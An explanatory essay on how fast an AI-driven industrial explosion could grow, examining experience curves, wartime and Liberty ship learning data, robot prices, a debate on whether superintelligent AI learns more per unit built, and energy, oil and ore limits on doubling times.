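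To estimate how likely an explosion is, a forecaster needs a probability for each condition and has to judge how the conditions are related. Suppose there are three: AI can do nearly all the work, robots become cheap and durable, and governments allow the expansion. If each has a 70% chance and they are independent, the chance that all three hold is 34%. If they always hold or fail together, it is 70%. The disagreement over whether AI research and robotics will advance together therefore matters for the probability of an explosion as well as its timing. Meeting one condition can also make another less likely. Very rapid progress in AI makes capable robots more likely, but it may also frighten governments into stopping the expansion.

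Erdil and Besiroglu estimated about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of this century. They reached this estimate by judging each argument in turn, and warned against much confidence in it because it relies on growth models in conditions far outside the data economists have used to test them.

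## Experience curves and shrinking doubling times

Binder's growth rates assume that production methods stay fixed. But manufacturers usually get better with practice. If automated industry did too, each doubling would take less time than the one before.

In 1936 Theodore Wright, who later headed American aircraft production in the Second World War, found that the cost of making a given aeroplane fell by about a fifth each time the total number built doubled. Researchers have since found similar patterns for many products. They call the pattern an experience curve, or Wright's law:

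cost = c × (cumulative production)^(−b)

Cumulative production is the number of units ever made, c is the cost of the first unit, and b sets how quickly the cost falls. The number of times cumulative production has to double before the cost halves, d, is often easier to think about than b. Since b = 1/d, a small d means fast learning. Each doubling lowers the cost by a fraction 1 − 2^(−1/d).

Suppose manufacturers have built 100,000 robots and the latest ones cost $100,000 each. If d, the number of doublings in cumulative production needed to halve the cost, is 3, then the cost falls by 21% with each doubling, to $79,000 at 200,000 robots, $63,000 at 400,000 and $50,000 at 800,000. After ten doublings, at about 100 million robots, a new one would cost about $10,000. If d were 10, it would still cost $50,000. If d were 1, it would cost about $100, which might be less than the price of the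 metal in it.

### From cheaper machines to faster growth

In Davidson and Hadshar's model, halving the cost of making machines doubles the growth rate, because the same robots and factories can then build twice as many new ones a year. A doubling time of one year, for example, falls to six months.

Construction delays weaken this step. With the half-year lag from Binder's simple model, the same improvement raises the growth rate by about two-thirds instead of doubling it. The step also requires everything in the loop to get cheaper, including the factories.

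To find out how quickly costs might fall, Davidson and Hadshar collected values of d from other industries.

| Sector | Doublings to halve cost (d) | Fall in cost per doubling | What has to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 | 7–50% | Units made |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 | 24–50% | Units made |
| Energy | 2–10 | 7–29% | Units made |
| Other, mostly electrical | 2–5 | 13–29% | Units made |
| Farming | 2–10 | 7–29% | Research effort |
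| Whole economy | 3 | 21% | Research effort |
| Moore's law (computer chips) | 0.2 | 97% | Research effort |
| Industrial robots | 1 | 50% | Units made |

They conclude that the number of robots will probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubles.

### Where the values of d come from

The first four rows draw on *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013), which uses yearly costs and production for 62 technologies, with between 10 and 39 years of data for each. Nagy and colleagues included every technology for which they could find enough data, but researchers are more likely to publish experience curves for products whose costs are falling.

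Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, reused most of this database and warned that it was not representative. They also started from technologies that had improved significantly, which leaves out failures. Of their 51 technologies, 41 have a d between 1 and 5, and the median is 1.7. At face value, the data support Davidson and Hadshar's range, although chemicals make up a large part of the list.

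The figures for farming, chips and the whole economy mean something else. They come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, who measured how much research it takes to keep a technology improving. In their model:

growth rate of technology = growth rate of research effort / β

β is the number of times research effort has to double for the technology to become twice as good. A 2017 draft of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* puts it at 3.4 for the whole economy and 0.2 for chips. Most of the crop estimates lie between 2.5 and 7.2.

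Davidson and Hadshar use β as if it were d. They assume that whenever the number of robots doubles, research on robots doubles too, because engineers have twice as many robots to experiment with. That is plausible, but it would require the owners to expand their laboratories as fast as their production lines, and a company can copy a factory without doing any research.

The choice of what to count explains most of the gap between Moore's law and other technologies. Sustaining Moore's law now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, according to Bloom and colleagues. That is about four doublings of research effort, during which chip density doubled about twenty times. But manufacturers also made vastly more transistors, and when Lafond and colleagues counted those instead, their data gave a d of 1.2, close to the value for hard disks. A robot industry that learned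 as well as the chip industry would therefore have a d of about 1 if measured by units made.

### How long a series of shrinking doublings takes

Let T be the length of the first doubling. After it, machines cost 2^(−1/d) times as much as before, so the second doubling takes T × 2^(−1/d). Each later doubling shortens by the same factor. Adding up unlimited doublings gives a finite time:

total time = T / (1 − 2^(−1/d))

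The first n doublings take a fraction 1 − 2^(−n/d) of this total. The table gives the times in years when the first doubling takes one year.

| d | 3 doublings (8×) | 10 doublings (about 1,000×) | 30 doublings (about a billion×) | Unlimited doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 3.0 | 10.0 | 30.0 | Never |
| 10 | 2.8 | 7.5 | 13.1 | 14.9 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 5.8 | 7.6 | 7.7 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
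| 1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Real growth can't continue like this. The thirtieth doubling would take seven weeks at d = 10, about a week at d = 5 and 11 hours at d = 3. At d = 1 it would take less than a tenth of a second, which is too short for a robot to pick up a part. The formula is missing a limit, such as a minimum doubling time.

The first d doublings take exactly half the total time, because the doubling time has halved by then and the remaining series is a copy of the whole at half the length. Even slow learning therefore matters a great deal over thirty doublings but little over three. Growing eightfold, which is three doublings, takes 2.8 years with a d of 10 and 2.4 years with a d of 3.

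Doubling times can also shorten without any learning. In Binder's model, while the economy is being rebuilt, energy output first doubles in about four years and then doubles again in about two. Fitting an experience curve to these two doublings would give a d of 1, even though the model includes no learning.

### Does production cause the fall in cost?

Davidson and Hadshar's step works only if making more units itself lowers the cost. Solar panels show why this is hard to establish. In the 41 years of data that Lafond and colleagues used, the price of a panel fell by about 11% a year while cumulative production grew by about 37% a year. An experience curve with a d of 2.6 fits this well. But the price might also have fallen by 11% a year however many panels people made, because of research or better materials from other industries. As long as production grows at a steady rate, both explanations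 predict the same prices.

Experience curves and time trends give very different predictions for an industrial explosion. If cumulative production of solar panels doubled every year, their cost would halve in 2.6 years under the experience curve, compared with almost six under the time trend. If production doubled every month, the time trend would imply a cost reduction of only about 1% per doubling.

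Some of the fitted curves are hard to believe as measures of learning. The cost of isopropyl (rubbing) alcohol fell by about 4% a year while cumulative production grew by only 2%. An experience curve fitted to these figures implies that each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 69%, compared with 38% for computer memory. It seems much more likely that chemical plants were improving for other reasons while production grew slowly.

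Past forecasts can't settle the matter either. Nagy and colleagues fitted several formulas to the data available at various past dates and checked the predictions against what happened next. Wright's law forecast best, but a simple time trend was nearly as good. Production of almost every technology had grown roughly exponentially, so the two formulas gave nearly the same predictions.

Reverse causation is also a problem, since a lower price leads people to buy more. Because of these difficulties, the economist William Nordhaus argued in 2014 that most estimates of b are too high. *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) reports that he considered values between 0 and 0.5 realistic. That means a d of at least 2, which would rule out the faster end of Davidson and Hadshar's range.

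### Evidence from the Second World War

Wartime production helps separate the effect of experience from the effect of time. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, studied American military production, for which demand depended much more on the course of the war than on price. Production rose steeply, levelled off and then fell, so cumulative production tracked time less closely than usual. Ford's output of its M-20 armoured car, for example, peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the next spring. The labour needed for each car kept falling even as output dropped, which suggests that accumulated experience mattered more than the current scale of production.

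They assembled three datasets and estimated the effect of experience after allowing for a time trend. The last column shows what the formula from the previous table gives for each estimate, again assuming that the first doubling takes one year.

| Wartime data | Fall per doubling due to experience | d | Share of the fall due to the time trend | Years for 30 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour needed for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 14% | 4.6 | 33% | 7 |
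| Unit costs of more than 500 products | 4% | 18 | 60% | 18 |
| Contract prices for broad groups of goods | 7% | 9 | 54% | 13 |

Experience lowers costs, then, but accounts for only about half of the fall. The published version of the study, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), reaches the same conclusion. Two of the three values of d lie well outside the range of 1 to 5. The contract-price estimate is imprecise and statistically hard to distinguish from no learning.

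The unit costs are probably the best guide to an automated economy. The labour figures come mostly from aircraft, which improved unusually fast, and labour per unit can fall simply because a plant buys more machinery. Lafond and colleagues cite later research which found that additional equipment produced much of the gain in building Liberty ships, cargo vessels that American yards built in large numbers and that economists had treated as a classic case of learning by doing. Robots make labour cheap to begin with, so an industrial explosion speeds up only if machinery and materials get cheaper too.

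The wartime figures may be too pessimistic. A time trend includes improvements an industry gets from other industries, such as better alloys or machine tools. If every industry were doubling each year, those improvements might arrive faster too. Lafond and colleagues looked for such an effect by adding total war spending to their equations, and found nothing consistent. But the war lasted only a few years, and its factories mostly mass-produced fixed designs, so the researchers could easily have missed a slower exchange of ideas between industries.

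A d between 5 and 10 seems at least as plausible as one between 1 and 5. If the first doubling took one year, a thousandfold expansion would take six to seven and a half years with a d of 5 to 10.

### What robot prices show

The d of 1 for robots comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which has not published its raw data. Korus (2017), in *Industrial Robot Cost Declines Should Trigger Tipping Points in Demand*, reported that the cost of industrial robots had roughly halved with each doubling of cumulative production. Korus used this to forecast that by 2025 a robot would cost less than $11,000 and annual sales would reach 3.4 million.

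Sales fell far short of the forecast. Factories installed just over 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026). Prices also appear to have been higher than forecast. In January 2026, IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) valued a year's installations at a record $16.7 billion. Dividing that value by IFR's 2024 count of 542,000 robots, as reported by China Daily (2025), gives about $31,000 per robot. This is above even the $24,000 that the Boston Consulting Group had predicted and that Korus had called far too conservative.

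Low sales don't explain the high price. With a d of 1, the 50–60% fall that Korus expected required cumulative production to double only once or slightly more. Davidson and Hadshar say the world's robot stock most recently took six years to double, so cumulative production probably grew by about that much between 2017 and 2025. The comparison is rough because IFR's average may include bigger or more complex robots than ARK's, but it doesn't support a d of 1.

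A later ARK series is also less optimistic. As quoted by the consultancy EY, it shows the average price falling from $47,000 in 2011 to $23,000 in 2022, which means it halved in eleven years. If the stock doubled every six years throughout, it doubled almost twice in that time, which gives a d of about 1.8.

Prices of humanoid robots have fallen much faster. *How much will robots cost in the future*, by RethinkX, a think tank that promotes the idea of rapid technological disruption, reports that one leading manufacturer's average price fell from about $85,000 in 2023 to $25,000 in 2025. That implies a d of 1.1 if the company's cumulative production grew fourfold over the same period, or 2.3 if it grew sixteenfold. An average price can also fall because a company starts selling smaller, simpler models. Two years of prices from a very young industry are weak evidence of what would happen once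 companies had made millions of robots.

### If factories and mines learn more slowly than robots

In Binder's calculations, making robots and computing free shortens the doubling time by only about a month, so even a reliable experience curve for robots would be little help in predicting how far the doubling time could fall. For growth to accelerate much, construction, machinery, metals and power stations all have to get cheaper.

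Lafond and colleagues' estimates of d for energy and metals vary widely: 2.6 for solar panels, about 4 to 5 for aluminium, 7.6 for magnesium and 14 for wind turbines. Nagy and colleagues did not expect electricity from coal to get cheaper. None of the 51 technologies is a steelworks, a mine, a machine tool or a factory building, although a self-copying economy would mostly have to make those.

Inputs whose costs fall slowly soon dominate the total cost. Suppose half the cost of expanding industry is for inputs with a d of 1 and half is for inputs with a d of 10. After ten doublings, the inputs with a d of 1 cost almost nothing, and those with a d of 10 account for more than 99% of the remaining cost. Thirty doublings take 7.5 years, compared with 2.0 if every input had a d of 1. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that equipment with a less favourable experience curve could hold back growth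 if it had no substitute.

Old industries face a further delay, because experience depends on everything an industry has ever made. Few humanoid robots have been made so far, so doubling their cumulative production is easy. An industry whose output has long grown by 3% a year has already made about 33 years' worth of current output. If its output began doubling every year, output would have to double four or five times before cumulative production doubled once. With a d of 3, costs would halve only after more than seven doublings of output.

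The wartime data contain a possible example. The Army's Quartermaster service bought clothing and other common goods that American firms had made in large quantities before the war. Its contract prices rose during the war, while those of most other services fell.

*Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) already applies experience curves to the parts of a fusion plant that should benefit from repetition, such as magnet modules and standardised buildings, instead of assuming one rate for the whole plant. Binder's tables would allow a similar calculation, with a separate d for each industry.

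### Extending the curves beyond the data

Thirty doublings of cumulative production is far more than most industries have experienced. In Lafond and colleagues' data, production of ethylene, the raw material for many plastics, doubled about twice, primary aluminium five times and solar panels about eighteen times. Only transistors and computer memory passed thirty. Both kept getting cheaper throughout, which shows that an experience curve can last that long, but engineers could keep shrinking transistors in a way they can't shrink bridge cranes or blast furnaces.

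A small error in the slope also leads to a very large error in predicted cost over so many doublings. Lafond and colleagues derived a formula for the likely size of forecast errors. It gives a b of about 0.53, with a standard error of 0.14, when applied to their 13 years of ethylene data. An error of that size changes the predicted cost by 10% over one doubling and twentyfold over thirty, assuming that the curve keeps its shape and only the slope is uncertain.

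Cost forecasts are uncertain even over ordinary periods. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues predicted that home solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they predicted 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

The curve may not keep its shape, either. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright looked only at how manufacturers got better at building a fixed design. The cost of building the same machine can fall only so far, because each one contains the same metal. To cut the cost further, engineers have to redesign the machine, and most of the long curves in the data include many redesigns.

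Industry has also never learned at the speeds these models reach. The fastest-growing technology in Lafond and colleagues' list is the laser diode, which is used in optical drives and fibre-optic networks. Its cumulative production doubled about every ten months, close to the pace that Davidson and Hadshar expect at the start. Its d was 3.7, about two to three times as high as those of transistors, memory and hard disks, whose production grew more slowly. A time trend would produce this pattern, because rapid growth leaves less time for outside improvements during each doubling, but one product is weak evidence.

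Some lessons take a fixed amount of time to learn, however many units a company makes. If a new gearbox fails after six months of use, a company that doubles its robots every month will have 64 times as many by the time it finds out. AI systems might predict some of these failures, but they would discover the rest only when the gearboxes broke.

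## Whether smarter AI learns more from each unit built

These experience curves all describe industries that people ran. AI engineers might learn more from each robot or factory than people do. A critic in the LessWrong comments on Davidson and Hadshar's post argued that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person, would learn faster, run fewer experiments and need less hands-on practice. The critic concluded that it should have a smaller d, halving costs in fewer doublings.

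Davidson agreed that AI would learn more from each unit but disagreed that d would change. If a superintelligence learns ten times as much from each robot as people do, then the first time production doubles under its control, it has as much experience as people would have after a twentyfold increase, so costs drop suddenly. After that, each doubling of production again doubles experience, and costs fall at the old rate. In Davidson's example, if human engineers could cut the doubling time to one month by the time there were 100 billion robots, a superintelligence would do it with 10 billion.

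If Q is cumulative production, ten times the learning replaces Q with 10Q in the experience curve:

cost = c × (10Q)^(−1/d) = 10^(−1/d) × c × Q^(−1/d)

If d is 3, costs are 54% lower at every level of production, but each further doubling still lowers them by 21%. On a chart with logarithmic scales, the line shifts down and keeps its slope, whereas the critic expected a steeper line.

### Ten-year-old engineers and a rope bridge

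The critic tested Davidson's argument by applying it to less intelligent builders, imagining that wealthy parents paid a group of mediocre ten-year-olds to build robots. If less intelligence only meant learning a tenth as much from each robot, the children's robots would be as good and as cheap at a million a year as Tesla's at 100,000 a year.

Davidson did not defend that conclusion, because the children might never make a working robot, or might stop learning while the cost was still very high. He suggested instead that everyone follows the same curve, but less capable engineers reach a plateau where more practice no longer lowers the cost. People might reach such a plateau while a superintelligence kept lowering the cost.

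Davidson's main objection to a steeper slope was that AI's advantage over people would have to grow forever, and he asked why it should. Suppose d is 3 for people and 1.5 for AI. After ten doublings of cumulative production, a roughly thousandfold increase, AI has cut costs as far as people would after twenty, a roughly millionfold increase. AI has therefore learned about a thousand times as much from each unit as people would have. After twenty doublings, its advantage is about a millionfold.

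The critic replied that the ratio rises without limit whenever people reach a plateau and AI doesn't, since no amount of production would then let people catch up. The ratio can also be very large when engineers get something right the first time. Using physics and precise measurements, modern engineers can build, on their first attempt, a rope bridge that holds a hundred men, where an ancient culture might have needed a thousand failures. Food scientists can detect a toxin and add a cooking step to remove it, while traditional cultures might have taken thousands of years to find that step by trial and error.

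These examples show that knowledge can replace a great deal of practice, but a steeper slope requires the modern engineers to also improve faster from their second bridge to their hundredth. The examples don't show this, and a large one-time gain explains the bridge equally well. The critic's example of a plateau was firewood, whose price probably stayed about the same for hundreds of thousands of years, until mechanised logging, even though production grew enormously. That is a guess about prehistoric prices, but it fits Davidson's view that costs level off near the limits of a technology and fall again only when research produces a new one.

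### Why costs fall more slowly with experience

The disagreement depends on why each improvement takes more experience than the last. With a d of 3, each halving of cost takes eight times as much cumulative production as the previous one. Davidson thought the usual explanation was that improving a more complex technology takes exponentially more work. A smarter engineer does more of that work per robot, but each halving still takes eight times as much work as the one before, so the slope stays the same.

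Davidson accepted another possible reason, that people may get worse at improving a technology as it becomes more complex. If the work grows 2.8-fold with each halving and people also become 2.8 times slower at it, the two multiply to give the eightfold increase. An AI system that didn't slow down would face only the 2.8-fold increase, which corresponds to a d of 1.5. Davidson called this plausible, and it would give AI the permanently steeper slope that the critic proposed.

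Davidson also conceded that AI's advantage could be far more than tenfold. People took a long time to develop the scientific method, which then let them learn much more from each experiment. A superintelligence might find an equally large improvement in how to develop technology and learn 10,000 times as much from each unit as people do. If the gain came all at once, a d of 3 would shorten a one-year doubling to 17 days, which is less than the time needed to build a factory. If it came gradually, it would look like a steeper slope.

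The critic also changed position, calling the one-time shift plausible and ending with a forecast that combined steeper slopes with several one-time gains. If AI became ten times better at learning with each tenfold increase in production, the combined effect would be the same as halving d from 3 to 1.5. AI might well keep improving this way, since Davidson and Hadshar expect industrial growth to supply it with more energy and computing power. But they don't estimate how much the extra computing power would improve its engineering ability.

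### What each view does to the timetable

The table compares these possibilities for a first doubling that would take one year without any AI advantage. Times are in years except in the last column.

| Assumption | 3 doublings | 10 doublings | Unlimited doublings | Length of the eleventh doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI advantage (d = 3) | 2.42 | 4.37 | 4.85 | 36 days |
| AI learns ten times as much from every unit, including past ones | 1.13 | 2.03 | 2.25 | 17 days |
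| AI learns ten times as much, but only from new units | 1.77 | 2.69 | 2.91 | 17 days |
| Steeper slope (d = 1.5) | 2.03 | 2.68 | 2.70 | 4 days |
| Human engineers who stop improving after six doublings | 2.42 | 4.64 | Never | 91 days |

The tenfold shift in the second row multiplies every doubling time by 10^(−1/3), or 0.46. It gives a faster timetable than the steeper slope, although the critic was arguing for faster growth. The shift immediately shortens the first few doublings, which take up most of the time, whereas the steeper slope takes several doublings to have much effect. The steeper slope gives shorter doublings from the fifth onwards, but by then there is little time left to save.

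Davidson's sudden drop requires AI to learn ten times as much from robots that people have already built. AI might manage this if the factories kept detailed records of production and repairs. Without such records, the extra learning begins with the first robot that AI builds, and the unlimited series takes 2.91 years, slightly longer than with the steeper slope.

If people reach a plateau and AI doesn't, the AI timetable is still the one in the first row, and the human timetable falls behind it. In the example, the delay is about three months over ten doublings and almost five years over thirty. Forecasters who had extended the human curve in a straight line would already have the right forecast for AI.

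AI's advantage saves less time in industries that learn slowly. With a d of 10, ten times the learning shortens each doubling by only a fifth, so ten doublings take 5.9 years instead of 7.5. Halving d to 5 gives almost the same result, 5.8 years. For steelworks and construction, then, whether AI shifts the learning curve or steepens it would matter little over the first thousandfold expansion.

The forecast may also already include some of the shift, because Davidson and Hadshar's one-year starting point includes their two- to fourfold speed-up from AI management. With a d of 3, ten times the learning makes machines 2.2 times cheaper, but applying that to the one-year figure could count the same improvement twice.

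### Whether firms and plants learn at different rates

The critic predicted that d would differ somewhat between car companies if anyone had the data to check, and reported that the AI model Claude seemed to agree. Davidson expected only temporary differences. He thought that one company could improve faster for a while, because companies start with different technology and learn different amounts from each car, but that their slopes would converge over a large enough increase in production. Neither gave figures for car makers.

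During the Second World War, 16 American shipyards built 2,580 Liberty ships to one standard design. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, describes a 1945 study by Searle which found that labour per ship fell by 12% to 24%, depending on the yard, with each doubling of the yard's cumulative output. Those rates correspond to d values of 5.4 and 2.5. Human-run yards building the same ship therefore differed about twofold in how fast they learned, as much as people and AI do in the steeper-slope example.

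Thompson also gives the labour used at the four largest yards. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the figures for the first and last ships and the number of Liberty ships each yard built.

| Yard | First ship (thousand hours) | Record ship | Last ship | Fall per doubling | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calship | 1,735 | 406 | 475 | 14% | 4.5 |
| Richmond No. 2 | 1,164 | 302 | 352 | 13% | 4.9 |
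| Bethlehem-Fairfield | 1,199 | 412 | 465 | 11% | 6.0 |
| Oregon | 1,058 | 294 | 530 | 8% | 8.4 |

Calship has the steepest slope, mainly because its first ship took so long. Its last ship still needed a third more labour than Richmond's. This is the kind of difference Davidson had in mind, and it means a steep slope is not a reliable sign of a good shipyard. Johnstone (2022), in *Projecting Future Costs with Improvement Curves*, warns cost estimators against using slopes to measure a production line's efficiency.

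Oregon seems to have learned most slowly, yet it built the ship that took the least labour of all. Its last Liberty ship took 80% more hours than that one, so the estimate depends heavily on which ship one chooses. Statistical methods that use all the ships don't remove the problem. In 1965 the economist Leonard Rapping analysed 15 yards together and found that output rose by 11% to 34% with each doubling of experience, depending on the equation. Those figures correspond to a d of 6.6 to 2.4, a wider range than Searle found between yards.

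### How much of the shipyards' improvement was learning

Rapping measured a yard's equipment by counting its ways, the berths where workers assembled the hulls. That number barely changed, so the yards seemed to produce more with the same equipment. Thompson found in wartime records that Calship's initial construction budget was about a third of what the government approved for the yard in total. After workers had begun 19 ships, the government approved $2.8 million for more prefabrication and welding facilities. After 50, it approved another $1.9 million, largely for cranes that could lift bigger sections. Investment rose along with the number of ships, so its effect looked like the effect of experience.

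The first ships were also slow because Calship was still building the yard around them. Thompson estimates that low productivity on roughly the first dozen ships may explain half of the wartime improvement. Productivity would also rise steeply at first in a robot factory that started work before all its machines had arrived, even if its engineers learned nothing.

Some of the speed came from worse work. Yards paid bonuses for fast welding and supervised it poorly, and more than a tenth of the Liberty fleet later developed fractures, some of them disastrous. The more productive a yard was when it built a ship, the more likely the ship was to crack.

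In a 1997 draft, Thompson concluded that learning explains almost none of Calship's improvement. The published version (Thompson 2001) is more cautious. It finds that estimates of learning change when they include the new investment data, and that part of the yards' gain came at the expense of quality. Even if the draft's conclusion is right, some learning may still have contributed through investment, because experience can show managers which equipment to buy. The admiral who helped run the programme told Congress that extra spending often came from "everybody thinking of something new they wanted". He also went from yard to yard describing what others did better. But Thompson argues that Calship's major investments were responses to larger orders.

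Much of the early research on learning was about aircraft plants. Asher's *Cost-Quantity Relationships in the Airframe Industry* (1956) examined whether the usual straight line described aircraft costs accurately, which bears directly on plateaus. But according to Thompson, Asher considered the wartime data too aggregated and unreliable to show how much learning mattered. In a paper on products made at more than one site, Johnstone (2022) gives the example of the Boeing 787, built in both Washington State and South Carolina. In such cases, estimators have to work out how much the second plant can learn from the first. AI-run plants could probably share their lessons more completely than human-run ones, but that could be another one-time gain.

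Better memory would also be a one-time gain if production grew at a constant rate. Suppose that each year a company doubles its cumulative production but forgets half of what it has learned. It always has half the experience it would have had if it forgot nothing, so perfect memory would double its experience once without changing the slope. The gain could be tiny in practice. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) found much less forgetting than earlier studies had, and possibly none.

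The shipyard data support the critic's prediction that measured slopes differ between producers, but they don't show that more capable producers have permanently steeper slopes. Differences in starting point, equipment and quality could account for much of the variation, and about eight doublings at a single yard are too few to show whether the slopes would eventually converge.

### What would tell a shift from a steeper slope

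Early cost data from an AI-run industry would probably not settle the matter. If AI learned ten times as much as people from each new robot, but no more than people from those already built, d would appear to be 0.9 over the first doubling, 2.0 over the second and 2.5 over the third, and would then drift back towards 3. After three doublings, robots would cost 24% of the original price, compared with 25% if d were permanently 1.5, a difference too small to detect in a real factory's accounts.

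The difference becomes clear after six doublings, when robots would cost 12% of the original price under the one-time shift and 6% under the steeper slope. But if the first doubling took one year, six doublings would take about two and a half years in either case. By then, most of the time in the unlimited series would have passed, so the answer would come too late to be much use in a forecast.

Comparing two AI systems, one more capable than the other, could give an earlier answer if each ran a plant making the same product. At each cost per unit, researchers would divide the number of units the weaker system had to build to reach that cost by the number the better system had to build. If greater intelligence brings only a one-time gain, this ratio should settle at a constant value. If it makes the learning curve steeper, the ratio should keep growing as costs fall. If the weaker system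 reaches a plateau, its costs should stop falling at some level while the better system's continue to fall along the same line as before.

Both plants would need the same equipment and quality standards, or the comparison would repeat the mistakes of the Liberty ship studies. The comparison would be quickest with a small, new product, since output doubles six times between 100 and 6,400 units. The researchers would have to exclude the first units, because a plant that starts badly can appear to improve quickly.

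## Energy, materials and the shortest possible doubling time

Every new factory takes energy and materials to build, however quickly AI engineers learn. A reader of Davidson and Hadshar's post argued that the energy requirement sets a minimum doubling time for a factory that runs on solar power. Before the factory can copy itself, its panels have to collect enough energy to make the copy's panels. The time this takes is called the energy payback time.

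### Energy payback

Suppose a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and delivers 10 megajoules a day. It repays its energy in ten days. If all the energy goes into making more panels, then:

maximum growth rate = 1 / energy payback time

The shortest doubling time is 0.693 times the payback time, or about seven days here, because new panels start collecting energy as soon as they are finished.

The reader cited a review of many studies for a solar panel payback time of one to four years, and a study of one turbine in north-eastern Brazil for a wind payback time of about half a year. By the formula, solar power could double every eight months to 2.8 years, and wind power every four months. But these figures cover only the panels and turbines. Building the rest of the factory also takes energy, and aluminium smelters and chip plants need energy storage because they can't shut down whenever it's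 cloudy. The reader therefore expected a complete solar or wind-powered factory to take years to copy itself.

More recent estimates are near the bottom of the solar range. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4: Cheap Power* reports that today's large silicon solar installations take about a year to generate the energy used to build them. The input-output tables, which count the energy used across the whole supply chain, give 1.6 years.

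Such a long payback time slows the whole economy. With emergency machine use, no offices and no construction delays, the economy in Binder's model grows at a rate of 1.15 a year on today's mix of fuels and doubles every seven months. If solar electricity replaces the fossil fuels, the growth rate falls to 0.48 a year and the doubling time rises to 1.4 years. A half-year construction lag would lengthen that to about 1.8 years.

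In the first part of the series, Binder allowed for both poorer ores and a switch to renewable power by doubling the capital that mining needs. This much smaller allowance lowered growth by only about 0.05 a year at current machine use, and the later result suggests it was too small. Most of the doubling times in the first three parts therefore describe an economy that still burns fossil fuels.

### How long oil and ores would last

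Oil would run short early. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, people have already extracted about half of all recoverable oil, and roughly 500 billion barrels of it went into making today's buildings and equipment. Quadrupling the stock of buildings and equipment would take another 1,500 billion barrels, which is all the recoverable oil left.

Even that is optimistic, because vehicles and chemical plants would also use oil during the expansion. Binder estimates that, including those uses, adding another copy of today's capital stock would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels. Oil would run out when the stock was about two and a half to three times its present size. Natural gas could last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size. There is enough coal for far more growth, but burning it would be catastrophic for the climate. A fourfold expansion is only two doublings,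 so the economy would have to switch to other energy sources within the first few years of rapid growth.

Metals would gradually become more expensive, because as miners use up the best deposits, they have to process more rock for each tonne of metal. Copper ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. Nearly all the copper ever mined, some 800 million tonnes, is still in use, so doubling the amount in use means mining about as much again. In an economy five times as large as today's, Binder expects new ore to contain 0.25% copper and mines to need twice as much capital per tonne as they do now. At ten times today's size, new ore would contain 0.15% copper and mines would need more than three times as much capital per tonne.

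At concentrations below about 0.1%, copper no longer forms separate mineral grains, and extracting it from ordinary rock could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as extracting it from ore. Manufacturers would probably switch to aluminium before resorting to that. Aluminium ore is plentiful, and although an aluminium cable has to be thicker than a copper one to carry the same current, it weighs half as much.

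Binder expects the capital needed per tonne to rise two- to threefold for copper, nickel, lead and zinc over the first several doublings, and about 1.5-fold for iron. Mining accounts for only about 4% of the supply chain for new capital, so this lowers the growth rate of 0.79 a year by 0.02. Forethought's summary of Binder's July 2026 interview likewise says that scarcity of raw materials "isn't a hard barrier".

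One reader disagreed, calculating that extracting today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the whole economy produces. Manufacturers would use less of these metals as prices rose, but the reader noted that gold is fairly important in electronics. Binder's appendix on individual metals has no section on gold or silver. The calculation applies only once gold and silver ores have run out, so it doesn't show that a shortage would stop the first few doublings.

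Another reader objected that mines take too long to open. Finding a deposit and showing it is worth mining typically takes over a decade, planning and permits take 1.8 years, and construction takes 2.6. Davidson replied that a three-year delay doesn't mean a three-year doubling time. If the economy doubles every year, the owners can start building eight times as much mining capacity as they need today and have it ready in three years.

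The reply works for construction. If spending is spread evenly over 2.6 years, the average dollar is spent 1.3 years before the mine opens, and an economy that doubles every year grows 2.5-fold in that time. Mines therefore cost in effect 2.5 times as much, which the economy can afford because mining is such a small part of it. The reply is weaker for exploration. Two doublings of the amount of copper in use would take 2.4 billion tonnes, more than the 2.1 billion that geologists have identified. Unless aluminium replaced much of the copper, prospectors would have to find new deposits within a few years, and the first new mines would still open late if nobody had started building them before the boom.

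Davidson and Hadshar argue more broadly that resource shortages have never capped economic growth, because people found new deposits, used materials more efficiently or switched to others. A reader asked how far this record could support a forecast. The world economy has grown roughly 10,000 to 100,000 times larger over the past 10,000 years, so it would be surprising if shortages stopped the next tenfold expansion, but much less surprising if they stopped growth at some point in the next thousandfold expansion.

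### Solar panels that last one year

A second reader objected that no law of physics requires solar panels to take a year to generate as much energy as it took to make them. Plants such as duckweed double within days on sunlight alone. The first reader mostly agreed that the limit applied only to current technology. But panels can't become much more efficient, so shortening that time would mean using less energy to make them, and a panel too flimsy to survive a windstorm would be useless.

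Binder works out how far the energy needed to build a power system could fall. The thermodynamic speed limits that Binder discussed with Moorhouse in July depend on how much material the system needs and how much energy it takes to produce each kilogram. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the theoretical minimum energy, and that ratio has barely improved in decades, so most of the savings have to come from using less material.

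Today's solar panels are heavy because they have to survive outdoors for 25 years. If the number of panels doubles every few months, it makes more sense to build light ones that last a year. Binder's design is a thin plastic film, like the sheeting farmers spread over soil, that robots roll out and staple to the ground. A square metre weighs 100 grams, takes about 4.1 megajoules to make and delivers an average of 40 watts. At 40 joules per second, it generates the energy used to make it in a little over a day.

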